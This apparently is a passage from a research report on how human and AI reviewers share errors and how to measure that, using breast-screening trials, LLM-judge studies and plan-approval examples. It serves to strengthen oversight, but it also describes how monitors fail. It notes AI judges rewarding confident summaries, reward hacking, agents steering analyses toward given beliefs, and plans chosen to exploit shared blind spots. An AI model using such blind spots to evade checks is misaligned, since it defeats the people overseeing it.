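Counts of interval cancers also leave out some joint misses, because a slow-growing cancer may cause no symptoms before the next screening finds it. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, followed women at two British screening centres for 39 months and counted 136 interval cancers and 235 cancers found at the next round. The centres' records also contained fewer interval cancers than the national system did, so the researchers had to add cases to make up the number.

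### The Swedish trial

A randomised trial avoids part of this problem, because undetectable cancers should be about equally common in both groups. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 Swedish women. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

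| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI (about 82 cases against 93), but the difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse, and it did.

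The improvement in detection was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence about joint misses than it seems, because the detection figure rises when screening finds more cancers, even if just as many appear later. The figure is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the rates of cancers found at screening as 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If interval cancers had been equally common in both groups, at 1.76 per 1,000, the AI group's figure would still have been 78.4%. Most of the extra cancers were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the same paper presents as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

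A health service can use these results directly to decide how to organise screening, especially as AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. But the results provide little evidence of how far the AI's errors overlap with a radiologist's, because the trial compared two complete systems. The radiologists saw the AI's marks, and the AI's score determined how many of them read each mammogram. A system can do well because the AI directs attention to the right mammograms, even if it makes mostly the same mistakes as the radiologists.

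### When the AI reads separately

Researchers have measured the overlap by running AI systems on old mammograms with recorded human verdicts. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) did this for just over a million examinations from the Norwegian programme, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently. The results below are for the 7,789 known cancers, with the AI set to clear the 90% of mammograms it scored as least suspicious.

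| 7,789 cancers | AI cleared | AI did not clear |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 423 | 5,554 |
| Interval cancers | 1,116 | 696 |

If the errors had been independent, the radiologists and the AI would both have missed about 358 cancers. They actually both missed 1,116, which gives a correlation (phi) of 0.58. But cancers that nobody could have seen make the overlap look larger than it was. If 41% of the interval cancers were invisible, as in the review of 46 cases, and the AI cleared 90% of those, as it did with mammograms in general, both would have missed about 450 visible cancers, and phi would fall to about 0.38. With the Swiss figure of 69%, invisible cancers would account for all 1,116. The correlation therefore depends heavily on how many cancers radiologists judge to have been invisible, and they make that judgement when they already know where the cancer was.

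Using British data, Warren and colleagues combined the first human reader's original verdicts with those of Google's mammography AI. Of the 723 cancers found within 39 months, the first reader and the AI had both cleared 34.6%, compared with 44.3% for the first and second human readers.

Part of the AI's advantage came from flagging more women. At least one reader recalled 11.8% of the women without cancer when the second reader was the AI, compared with 8.7% when it was a person. The human readers were not fully independent either. A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), shows that second readers at four of five screening services, including these two centres, could see the first reader's decision.

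In a laboratory test, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, showed second readers the marks of a first reader, either a radiologist or an AI. The second reader missed the cancer in 32 of 52 readings (62%) when the first had missed it, but in only 13 of 316 (4%) when the first had found it. Some of the cancers the first reader missed were no doubt hard for anyone to see, so copying can't explain the whole difference.

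Much of the AI's contribution in the British study disappeared when people settled the disagreements. Pairs of human readers reviewed the disputed cases and overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI, 80 of them for cancers that were found only later. After these reviews, the share of cancers detected was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% with two people. The reviewers had reason to doubt the AI, which had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 overruled cases that the researchers could check. They also correctly dismissed 2,307 of its false alarms. Still, a hospital that recorded only final decisions would count the 93 cancers as missed by the whole system, although the AI had recommended recall.

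Even when a study doesn't publish how many cancers the AI and the human reader both cleared, their separate totals can limit that number. Oberije, Sharma and colleagues (2023) compared an AI with first readers who had worked alone, in *Comparing Prognostic Factors of Cancers Identified by Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Human Readers*. Several of them work for the AI's maker. Of 293 interval cancers, the AI flagged 93 and the first readers 21, so the number cleared by both must be between 179 and 200. Independent errors would give about 186, which is within that range, so the totals are compatible with almost any correlation between the errors.

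To separate missed cancers from invisible ones, *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) had experienced radiologists review the earlier mammograms of 729 Australian women with cancer, all of which two radiologists had originally reported as normal. The reviewers judged that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible and missed. Two AI models detected 83% and 80% of these missed cancers, compared with 90% and 87% of those the reviewers classed as true screen-detected cancers. The cancers that two radiologists had missed were therefore somewhat harder for the AI too, but it still detected most of them. The researchers had tuned the models on a collection in which half the women had cancer, so detection in ordinary screening could well be lower.

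### What a useful field record would contain

Review systems in daily use usually lack records of each reviewer's judgment before seeing the other's verdict, and of the correct answer for items on which they agreed. Recording independent judgments is feasible in live work. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI served as an independent third reader.

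Errors in agreed cases are harder to discover in code review and content moderation than in breast screening, where cancer registries and the next scheduled examination reveal many errors within a few years. In code review, later bug reports could serve the same purpose as interval cancers, but they would reveal a flaw that both reviewers approved only if it caused a failure and someone traced the failure back to that change. A harmful post that a moderator and an AI both allowed might never be discovered unless a user complained. Without an audit of agreed items, a company in either field could see agreement rise every year without knowing whether its reviewers were improving or making more of the same mistakes.

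## Measuring shared error inside a review pipeline

A record of how often two reviewers agree cannot show how often they are both wrong. Suppose a human and an AI approve the same 900 of 1,000 plans and reject the same 100. Both may have judged every plan correctly, or both may have approved the same 20 bad plans and rejected the same 20 good ones. The records would be identical in either case, and a million more verdicts of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between them.

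Asking for scores instead of verdicts doesn't solve the problem. Suppose several AI judges all give two extra points to any plan with a confident summary. Their scores would look the same if those plans really were two points better. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves more generally that, without an outside reference or extra assumptions, neither the judges' scores nor the differences between them can reveal an error that all the judges share. Such errors can be a large part of the total. *Wrong Together* (2026) tested AI models that simulate people's answers to surveys and found that 58% of the variance in the models' errors was common to all of them. Adding the same error to every model's answers left the measured disagreement unchanged.

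### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Statisticians can estimate reviewers' error rates without an answer key. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the best-known method, which was meant to measure how accurately different observers recorded facts about patients. An analyst starts with a guess about which items are good, such as the majority verdict, and calculates how often each reviewer disagrees with it. The analyst then uses those error rates to improve the guess, giving more weight to accurate reviewers, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

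The method assumes conditional independence because, without some assumption, there are more unknowns than the data can determine. Two reviewers' verdicts fall into four patterns whose shares add up to 100%, so the record supplies only three separate numbers. But there are five unknowns: the base rate, and each reviewer's error rates on good and on bad items. Three reviewers produce eight patterns, which supply seven numbers for seven unknowns. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) confirms that three informative reviewers are enough if their errors are independent. Allowing for even one correlation adds an eighth unknown, and the data can no longer determine the answer.

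Suppose a company has a human reviewer, an AI and a third reviewer, each right on 80% of good items and 80% of bad ones, and half the items are bad. The third reviewer's errors are independent of the others', but the human's and the AI's have a phi of 0.5. The human and the AI then agree on 84% of items, and each agrees with the third reviewer on 68%. An analyst who assumed independence would reach these conclusions:

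| | Actual | Inferred from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Human's accuracy | 80% | 91% |
| AI's accuracy | 80% | 91% |
| Third reviewer's accuracy | 80% | 72% |
| Share of the human and AI's agreed verdicts that are wrong | 14% | 0.9% |

The analyst would trust the two reviewers who share their mistakes and might dismiss the one who could have caught them.

Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) found the same distortion in simulated data in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*. They generated 1,000 data sets of 500 patients, with results from four blood tests and a laboratory culture for each patient. In one version, the blood tests tended to miss the same infected patients, while the culture made independent errors and had a 1% false positive rate. An analysis that assumed that all five tests erred independently produced 95% intervals for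 the culture's false positive rate that contained the true value in only 8% of the data sets. The estimates were too high because the analysis tended to count the culture as wrong when it correctly detected an infection that all the blood tests had missed.

Treating one imperfect test as the truth was worse still. When Keddie and colleagues scored the blood tests against the culture in this way, none of the intervals for the blood tests' false positive rates contained the true value. A company that measures its AI reviewer by how often it matches the human's verdicts does something similar.

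Shared error also made the method fail on language models. Gorbett and colleagues used it to estimate each model's error rate on false claims. By the Fréchet bounds, two models' rate of false agreement can't exceed the lower of their error rates. For the models' text answers, the actual rate of false agreement was above the estimated ceiling in 132 of 379 combinations of model pair and dataset.

### Models that allow for dependence

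Later methods model the dependence, either by including a correlation for particular pairs of reviewers or by assuming a hidden property of each item, such as its difficulty, that affects several reviewers at once. But *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that the analyst needs to know which tests are dependent, ideally from understanding how they work.

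The choice of model can change the estimate a good deal. Keddie and colleagues reanalysed five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, on 320 patients in Thailand. The estimated share of infections that the culture detected was 60% when the model assumed the blood tests were dependent only in infected patients, 74% when it assumed this only in uninfected patients, and 67% when it assumed this in both. The last model fitted best, but the other two fitted almost as well. A company that estimated shared error this way could get quite different answers from equally reasonable models.

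Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give each pair of AI judges a coupling, which is positive if the two tend to vote alike and negative if they tend to vote differently. In one of their examples, two of three judges are very similar and the third tends to oppose them. On one item, the similar judges disagree and the third sides with one of them. Someone who assumed the judges were independent would be 97% sure of the wrong answer, even knowing each judge's error rates exactly. The correct probability is 4%. This pattern of votes turns up on only about one item in 400, so the example doesn't show that errors this large are common.

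On real data, their most flexible model was right more often than a weighted majority vote: 90% against 82% for judging whether a passage answers a question, 79% against 72% for toxic comments, and 68% against 61% for factual errors in summaries. These figures measure the accuracy of the combined verdict, not whether the model correctly estimated how often the judges were wrong together. Kohli's results are less encouraging, since established methods for combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even with access to the answer key.

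Another approach is to compare the judges with an outside reference, but noise in the reference looks like an error common to all the judges, as it does with a faulty answer key. Afrin and Shihab propose using two references whose errors are independent, and recommend ones that work in different ways, such as an exact computer check and a separate AI judge. The analyst measures the judges' errors against each reference separately, then calculates how the two sets of measurements vary together, which cancels the references' noise.

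A reference can also make the same errors as the judges. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows how to estimate the correlation between their errors from at least two judges and two references, if a single common factor explains all the errors they share. The method includes a test of that assumption, and both real panels Sunkavalli tried, one of human raters and one of AI models from six providers, failed it. The test would not detect a bias that affected every judge and every reference equally, and the method would count that bias as quality.

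### Re-checking a sample of agreed items

The most direct way to measure shared error is to have an expert re-check a random sample of the items that both reviewers approved. The share that turns out to be bad estimates the risk that remains after both reviews. This method doesn't require knowing either reviewer's error rate or how correlated their errors are.

Measuring shared error is difficult because it requires checking many items. If a share r of jointly approved items is bad, the chance of finding no bad ones in a random sample of n is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when r is roughly 3/n, so that is the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence when the sample contains no bad items.

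| Agreed items re-checked | Highest plausible error rate if none are bad | If one is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 11.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 0.8% |

If a team re-checks 40 items and finds nothing wrong, the result is still compatible with an error rate of 7%. In the earlier plan-approval example, the human working alone had a residual risk of 2.3%, so a clean sample of 40 wouldn't show that adding the AI had helped. Ruling out a rate of 0.5% takes about 600 items, and even a sample that large makes it hard to tell a good pair of reviewers from a mediocre one. It would contain about three bad plans on average if the reviewers' errors were independent, and about seven if the errors had a correlation of 0.4. In either case, the sample could easily contain five by chance.

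These figures assume that the expert is always right. If the expert catches only 70% of the bad items, finding no errors in a sample of 40 is compatible with an error rate of about 10%. If the expert misses the same flaws as the two reviewers, no sample size will reveal them, as with faulty answer keys. An expert who wrongly flags 1% of good items would report about nine errors in a sample of 600 that contained only three real errors, so someone should confirm each reported error.

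The expert also needs more information than the reviewers had. An expert who reads the same summary of a plan will probably approve it for the same reasons, but running the plan on a copy of the system may show what it deletes. The expert shouldn't know that both reviewers approved the item, so the sample should include some items that they rejected or disagreed on to prevent the expert from guessing.

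### Planting known errors

Bad plans are rare among those that both reviewers approved, so an expert who re-checks them spends most of the time on good ones. The team can avoid this by using seeded errors, which are plans it knows to be bad and places among the ordinary ones. It records how each reviewer responds to them and removes them before anyone acts on them. Companies that pay online workers to label data have long used questions with known answers in a similar way, to identify careless workers.

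Seeded bad plans let us estimate how often the AI approves bad plans that the human has approved, which is what the likelihood ratio of agreement most depends on. Suppose the human approves 20 of 100 seeded plans, and the AI approves 10 of those 20. The estimate is 50%, but with only 20 cases the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 70%. If the AI approves 95% of the good plans that the human approved, the likelihood ratio of its agreement could be anywhere from about 1.4, which would make the AI nearly useless as a second reviewer, to about 3.2, which would make it a fairly good one.

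The other 80 seeds, which the human caught, don't narrow this interval. An estimate accurate to within 10 percentage points needs about 96 human misses. That takes about 480 seeds if the human misses one in five, and about 1,900 if the human misses one in twenty. Evidence for pairing an AI with a reviewer is therefore hardest to collect when the reviewer is careful.

A larger worry is that seeded errors may not resemble natural ones, even if a team has checked that its reviewers miss both about equally often. In the earlier example where only subtle flaws fooled anyone, each reviewer missed 20% of bad plans, and the AI approved 80% of those the human missed. Now suppose the seeds are all moderately difficult, and each reviewer independently has a 20% chance of missing any one of them. Each reviewer still misses 20%, but the AI approves only 20% of the seeds the human missed, so it would wrongly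 appear to be an independent reviewer.

Seeds based on past failures are more realistic than invented ones, but they include only errors that somebody eventually noticed. The hardest errors to plant are those that nobody on the team would recognise as errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) looked closely at the cases where all four models on a panel gave the same wrong answer to a science question. After two exclusions, there were four among 198 questions, and the paper traces each to a shared convention or rule of thumb. In a physics problem about a particle accelerator, for example, all four models set up the calculation in the same way and answered 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. Someone who would set up the problem that way too could not have planted this error. (Not all four cases are so clear. In one, the models gave the correct energy per mole where the answer key had it per gram.)

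Planting many seeds can also change how people review. If half of the plans on a reviewer's screen are bad, the reviewer will probably look harder than when almost all are good, and the measured miss rate will be too low. Keeping seeds rare avoids this, but it then takes longer to collect enough of them.

### Estimating what both reviewers missed

When two reviewers each list the defects they find, as in code review, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many defects both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking the fish from one catch and seeing how many marked fish appear in the next.

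Suppose the human finds 40 real defects, the AI finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The AI found 30 of the human's 40, or 75%. If it found 75% of all defects, there must be about 67 in total (50 / 0.75). The two lists together contain 60, so about 7 are still undetected. The general formula is

estimated total = found by the human × found by the AI / found by both

This assumes that the AI is no more likely to find a defect that the human found than one the human missed, which is conditional independence again. If some defects are easy for both reviewers, their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. The same three counts fit many different totals:

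| Defects in total | Missed by both | Correlation between the reviewers' misses (phi) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | −0.32 |
| 67 | 7 | 0 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.41 |
| 150 | 90 | 0.53 |

A phi of 0.41 is not an extreme assumption. Shi and colleagues found the same value between human committees and AI models, though they measured it over all items, not just bad ones. At that correlation, the reviewers would have missed 40 defects instead of 7.

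The same calculation works for a pipeline that only approves and rejects, provided that someone confirms which rejected items were really bad. In the example with overlapping errors from the start of the report, each reviewer catches 80 of the 100 bad plans, and they both catch 74. The formula estimates 86.5 bad plans in total. Together they caught 86, so the estimate implies that about half a bad plan got past both, when 14 actually did. With independent errors, they would both catch 64, and the formula would correctly give 100 in total and 4 missed. Overlapping errors therefore lower the estimate of missed plans from 4 to almost zero while raising the true number from 4 to 14.

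The estimate will instead be too high if the human looks mainly for design problems and the AI mainly for coding slips, because their lists will overlap less than they would by chance. But since most measurements find positive correlations between people and AI systems, a team should usually treat the result as a minimum. If many defects remain even by this optimistic estimate, the review has not been thorough enough.

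### Catching reviewers in a contradiction

We can prove some shared errors without an answer key. Suppose one claim is that 61 is less than 72 and another is that 61 is greater than 72. Exactly one is true, so we know that a reviewer who accepts both has made a mistake, even without knowing which number is larger. If two reviewers accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one.

To measure this, Gorbett and colleagues took claims from existing datasets, paired each with its opposite, and had models judge every claim separately. One claim in each pair must be false, so the share of pairs in which two models each accept both claims is a lower bound on their false-agreement rate. The researchers call this bound the consistency floor. If two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one, their false-agreement rate is 10%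 and the floor is 6%.

The floor misses the other four because both models answered consistently, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one. Without labels, this looks the same as two reviewers agreeing on the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the floor is the best possible lower bound without labels or further assumptions. If the other claim in such a pair were the true one, a correct agreement would become a shared mistake, but the recorded verdicts would stay the same. For the same reason, the only certain upper bound is the share of pairs on which both models accept the same claim, which is usually far too high to be useful.

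The study covered 15 openly downloadable models from five families, with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. Its main comparisons used five datasets, four of which had suitable opposites for the floor. The researchers read each model's verdict both from the probability it gave to answering "yes" and from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Some models said "yes" to almost everything, so for most comparisons the researchers adjusted the cut-off for the "yes" probability until both methods classed the same number of claims as true.

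After that adjustment, the median share of jointly accepted claims that were false, across pairs of models, was 37% on the worst dataset. It was as low as 8% on another, and below 3% for simple facts such as which of two numbers is larger. The three harder datasets covered the sentiment of film reviews, questions about a passage, and whether one text follows from another. On those, the certified floor for the false share was 2% to 11%.

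The same models should produce a figure lower than 37% in a pipeline where 10% of items are bad, because one of the two claims in each test pair was false. The models also had to answer in a single word without reasoning first, and some of them were old and weak. The floor misses a larger share of false agreements as reviewers improve. With the original cut-off, text answers contradicted themselves so often that the floor detected 71% to 98% of false agreements. With the adjusted cut-off, it detected 30% to 78%. For one type of probe on the questions about a passage, it detected only 5%, and in 73% of the false agreements both probes judged the true claim false and the false claim true.

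Choosing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement. For one type of probe, the average error correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. For the other type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounted for only about half of false agreement, and the rest came from the models' individual error rates. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a company would learn far more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made the models. False agreement was lower for probes (9.1%) than for text answers (13.3%) because the probes made fewer errors, although those errors were at least as correlated.

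Gorbett and colleagues also tried to find the individual claims that both models had wrongly accepted. A classifier trained on labelled examples from the same dataset did this fairly well but was much less reliable on new datasets. A simpler method, which needed no further labels once the probes existed, ranked the jointly accepted claims by how close the less certain probe was to rejecting them. Of the claims in the top 10%, 23% were false, compared with 10% in a random selection. An expert with limited time would find more than twice as many errors this way, but would still need a random sample to estimate the overall error rate. The method requires access to the models' internal activity, which companies rarely have when they use a closed model.

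None of the reviewers in this study was a person. People would notice if they saw a claim and its opposite in a row, so a company would have to show them days apart, or give them to different reviewers and lose the guarantee. It would also have to write the opposites correctly, because accepting both claims is not an error if both are true. People who are mistaken about a plan also tend to be consistent. Grigorev, whose lost database was described at the start of this report, would presumably have said that the state file listed only the new resources and denied that it listed the live system. The agent would probably have said the same, and the check would have found no contradiction.

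### When there is no answer key

Reviewers can also approve opposite conclusions without making an obvious mistake. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same data and question but different prior beliefs. One question was whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. The researchers told half of the agents in a short paragraph that it does and the other half that it doesn't, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and chose one to report. The researchers ran 160 agents on four questions. The other three were about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

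The agents' conclusions tended to match the beliefs they had been given. On immigration, the gap between the two groups' average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who analysed the same data. Shuffling the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relationship, reduced the gap between the agent groups but did not eliminate it.

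An AI reviewer from a different company passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%). Three people with PhD-level training in statistics also judged a random 40 of them, and a majority passed 31 (78%). Analyses from both sides passed. The AI and the human majority gave the same verdict on 28 of the 40. The published agreement statistics imply that they both passed 24 and both failed 4. Two reviewers who judged at random, with the same pass rates on these 40, would have agreed on about 25, so the agreement between the AI and the humans is weak evidence of the quality of any particular analysis.

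The 24 joint approvals should not all be counted as false agreements. The reviewers had to judge whether an analysis contained an error serious enough to make its estimate untrustworthy, and many of their approvals may have been correct. Some results differed because agents measured different things, such as the number of immigrants in a country or the number arriving each year. But the agents still diverged when the researchers fixed in advance what everyone should estimate. Someone who read only one report, knowing that a human and an AI had both approved it, could easily take its conclusion as established when another report with both approvals had the opposite conclusion.

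The reviewers could not have discovered this because they saw only a description of the data and a summary of the chosen analysis, about as much as a reader of a published paper gets. They had no record of the other 99 models the agent had tried. Adding more experts would not have helped if they had been given the same summaries.

Miao and colleagues instead compare each reported result with the range of results that other acceptable analyses would give. For the immigration question, they collected 4,392 analyses that had passed the AI review. About 71% gave a negative effect and the rest a positive one, with statistically significant results in both directions. A reported result at the edge of this range deserves suspicion even if nobody can find a fault in it. The comparison cost about $100. It still relies on an AI reviewer to decide which analyses are acceptable, so a flaw that the reviewer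 consistently overlooks would distort the range too.

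## Rules for accepting, discounting and checking agreed verdicts

A company that has measured its reviewers' errors still has to decide how much to trust their agreement and when to check again. In the running example, 10% of plans are bad, the human and the AI each approve 20% of the bad plans and 95% of the good ones, and their errors correlate at 0.4. The table compares four rules for discounting their agreement. The last column shows how much damage a bad plan must do to justify another check of a jointly approved plan, assuming the check always catches a bad plan.

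| Rule | Residual risk after both approve | Another check pays if a bad plan costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Assume independent errors | 0.5% | 204 checks |
| Shrink the joint likelihood ratio | 1.2% | 84 checks |
| Use the measured rate at which the AI repeats the human's misses | 1.2% | 81 checks |
| Assume the AI adds nothing | 2.3% | 44 checks |

If a bad plan costs 100 times as much as a check, a company that assumes the AI and its reviewer make mistakes independently will skip the check and lose money as a result.

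An estimate that assumes the reviewers err independently needs only the base rate and each reviewer's error rates. In most measurements, people and AI systems share errors, so 0.5% is best treated as the lowest plausible risk unless the company has looked for overlap and found almost none.

Shrinking the likelihood ratio also requires the correlation, ρ. Two reviewers count as 2/(1 + ρ) independent ones, so each approval counts as 1/(1 + ρ) of an independent approval. Two independent approvals would have a joint likelihood ratio of 4.75 × 4.75, or 22.6. If ρ is 0.4, raising that ratio to the power 1/1.4 gives 9.3, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into about 83 to 1. A new pipeline can use the correlation from a similar task until it has its own data.

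The rule is less accurate elsewhere. In the earlier disease example, it puts the chance of disease after two flags at 30%, when the true figure is 12%. It can also mislead a company that uses one correlation for good and bad plans together. In the earlier comparison of two AIs, the one with the lower overall correlation had a residual risk of 1.3%, and the other had 0.5%. The rule gives 0.7% and 1.0% respectively, so the safer AI looks riskier. In a related result, Kohli found that weighting AI judges by their error correlations helped on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority vote on another.

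If the company measures the repeat rate, it doesn't need to estimate the correlation. It collects plans that the human wrongly approved, from seeded errors or audits, and counts how many the AI also approved. It makes the same count for good plans. In the example, the AI repeats 52% of the human's misses. With 96 misses, that rate is accurate to within about 10 percentage points, which puts the residual risk between 1.0% and 1.5%. This rule suits an established pipeline, but the company must remeasure the rate whenever the AI, the reviewers or the kinds of plan change.

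If you assume the AI adds nothing, you can estimate the risk from just the base rate and the more reliable reviewer's error rates. This assumption suits irreversible actions and pipelines where someone may be choosing plans to exploit flaws that both reviewers miss. Strictly speaking, the risk could reach 2.4%, for the reason given earlier.

### When nobody knows the correlation

Sometimes no rule offers a better guarantee than following one reviewer and ignoring the other. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021) consider someone who knows how reliable each source is but not how the sources correlate, and who wants the highest worst-case average payoff. They prove that with two possible states of the world and two possible actions, this person should follow the single best source and ignore the rest.

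In their example, half of the patients have Covid and half have flu. Treatment has a payoff of 30 for a Covid patient and -20 for a flu patient. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients, while a fever occurs in 50% of Covid patients and 90% of flu patients. Treating everyone who coughs gives an average payoff of 8.5, and treating everyone without a fever gives 6.5. No rule that combines the symptoms guarantees more than 8.5.

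The same reasoning applies to plans. For every 1,000 plans, also requiring the AI's approval might stop all 20 of the human's false approvals, or it might stop none and block 45 good plans. But a company that can rule out the most extreme overlap between the AI's mistakes and the human's would lose real protection by ignoring the AI. With more than two actions to choose from, the best guarantee usually comes from using several sources, each for the choice it informs best.

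Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person can be sure of gaining from an AI whose accuracy is uncertain. They assume the person knows how the AI's forecasts relate to their own, which is cheap to find out, but not how closely they follow the truth. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum relation to the truth, a small adjustment towards whatever is new in the AI's forecast is certain to reduce the average squared error. If the errors might be positively correlated, such an adjustment exists only when

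γ < δ × (1 − R²)

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two sides' errors, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and R² is the share of the variation in the truth that the human's forecasts explain. The better the human's forecasts are, the less shared error it takes to remove the guarantee. If they explain half of the variation, γ must be less than half of δ, and if they explain 90%, it must be less than a tenth of δ.

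Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. With an ordinary prompt, human and model errors correlated at 0.96 on a forecasting benchmark and at 0.22 on the results of 43 social science experiments. The 0.96 figure may be inflated. The average squared errors on that benchmark were 0.51 for people and 0.45 for the model, about twice the error from always answering 50%, which suggests a problem with the scoring.

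Prompting the model to reason differently from people made the correlation negative in only one of 12 attempts, which used a prompt for contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments. The model's own forecasts became less accurate in that attempt, but combining them with people's forecasts reduced the error by about 6%, compared with 3% under the ordinary prompt.

Confidence scores don't solve the problem either. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) study well-calibrated reviewers, meaning that plans they call 90% likely to be good turn out good 90% of the time. They prove that any fixed rule for combining their probabilities into a verdict will sometimes be less accurate than the worst reviewer, unless it essentially always follows the same reviewer.

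Suppose a human and an AI each judge the same 150 plans. Each gives 100 of them a 90% chance of being good, and 90 of those are good. Each gives the other 50 a 40% chance, and 20 of those are good. Working alone, each would approve 10 bad plans and reject 20 good ones, making 30 mistakes. Now suppose both give the same 90 good plans a 90% chance, but each gives a 90% chance to 10 bad plans that the other rates at 40%. A rule that follows the more confident reviewer on each plan approves all 20 of those bad plans and still rejects the 20 good ones, making 40 mistakes. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same result.

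The reviewers in this example are calibrated over all their plans but badly wrong on the ones they dispute. According to Peng and colleagues, a rule can avoid this problem if the reviewers' judgements are independent, or if someone has data on how their combined judgements relate to the truth. The measured repeat rate is such data. The theorem also makes an exception for a calibrated reviewer who is completely certain, so one reviewer could make the decisions while the other overrules only obvious errors.

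### Where to spend a third review

Suppose the company reviews 10,000 plans and can afford some third reviews.

| 10,000 plans, 1,000 of them bad | Plans | Bad plans among them | Checks needed to find one bad plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers approve | about 8,400 | 104 | 81 |
| The reviewers disagree | 705 | 192 | 3.7 |
| Both reviewers reject | about 900 | 704 | 1.3 |

A check is about 22 times as likely to find a bad plan among disputed plans as among jointly approved ones. But finding a bad plan only helps if the company would otherwise have run it. If the company blocks disputed plans, the 192 bad ones do no harm, and third reviews are mainly useful for releasing the 513 good ones. A third reviewer with the same error rates as the others, and independent errors, would release 487 good plans and 38 bad ones, raising the number of bad plans accepted from 104 to 142.

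If the human has the last word instead, the company runs 200 bad plans. If a third reviewer settled every dispute correctly, that would remove 96 of them. The other 104 would remain because both reviewers approved them. To find any of those, the company has to check plans that its reviewers agreed on.

It also matters who does the checking. *DIANOIA*, a paper on teams of AI agents, gives a formula for reviewers who sometimes all make the same mistake together. According to *DIANOIA* (2026), the share of bad plans that pass n such reviewers is

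ρ × p + (1 − ρ) × pⁿ

where p is each reviewer's false approval rate. With p at 20% and ρ at 0.4, two reviewers pass 10.4% of bad plans, three pass 8.5%, and no number of reviewers gets below 8%. A third reviewer of this kind who read all 8,400 jointly approved plans would catch about 19 of the 104 bad ones. One with the same false approval rate but independent errors would catch 83. Running the same AI again is worse still: Li and Hai found that a majority vote of three runs reduced the average loss by only 0.001.

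The company can prevent more damage with the same number of checks by choosing plans according to risk. Suppose that 5% of the jointly approved plans, or 420, could destroy data permanently, and that a bad plan in this group does 100 times as much damage as a bad plan outside it. If plans in the group are bad as often as the rest, it contains only about 5 of the 104 bad plans, but those 5 account for 84% of the expected damage. A company that can make only 420 checks should therefore check the plans in this group.

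Signs of doubt also help to find bad plans. If ranking plans by those signs worked as well as Gorbett and colleagues' ranking of jointly accepted claims, the top 840 plans would contain about 24 bad ones instead of 10.

However, risk-weighted checks leave most plans unexamined and would not reveal a whole type of error that the ranking had missed, so some checks have to be random. Chang and Zhang compare a random audit with hiring another reviewer. In their example, three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts accept 120 of those. Few of the accepted papers had more than one nomination, which implies that the AIs missed at least 150 acceptable papers, provided that the AIs tend to find the same papers.

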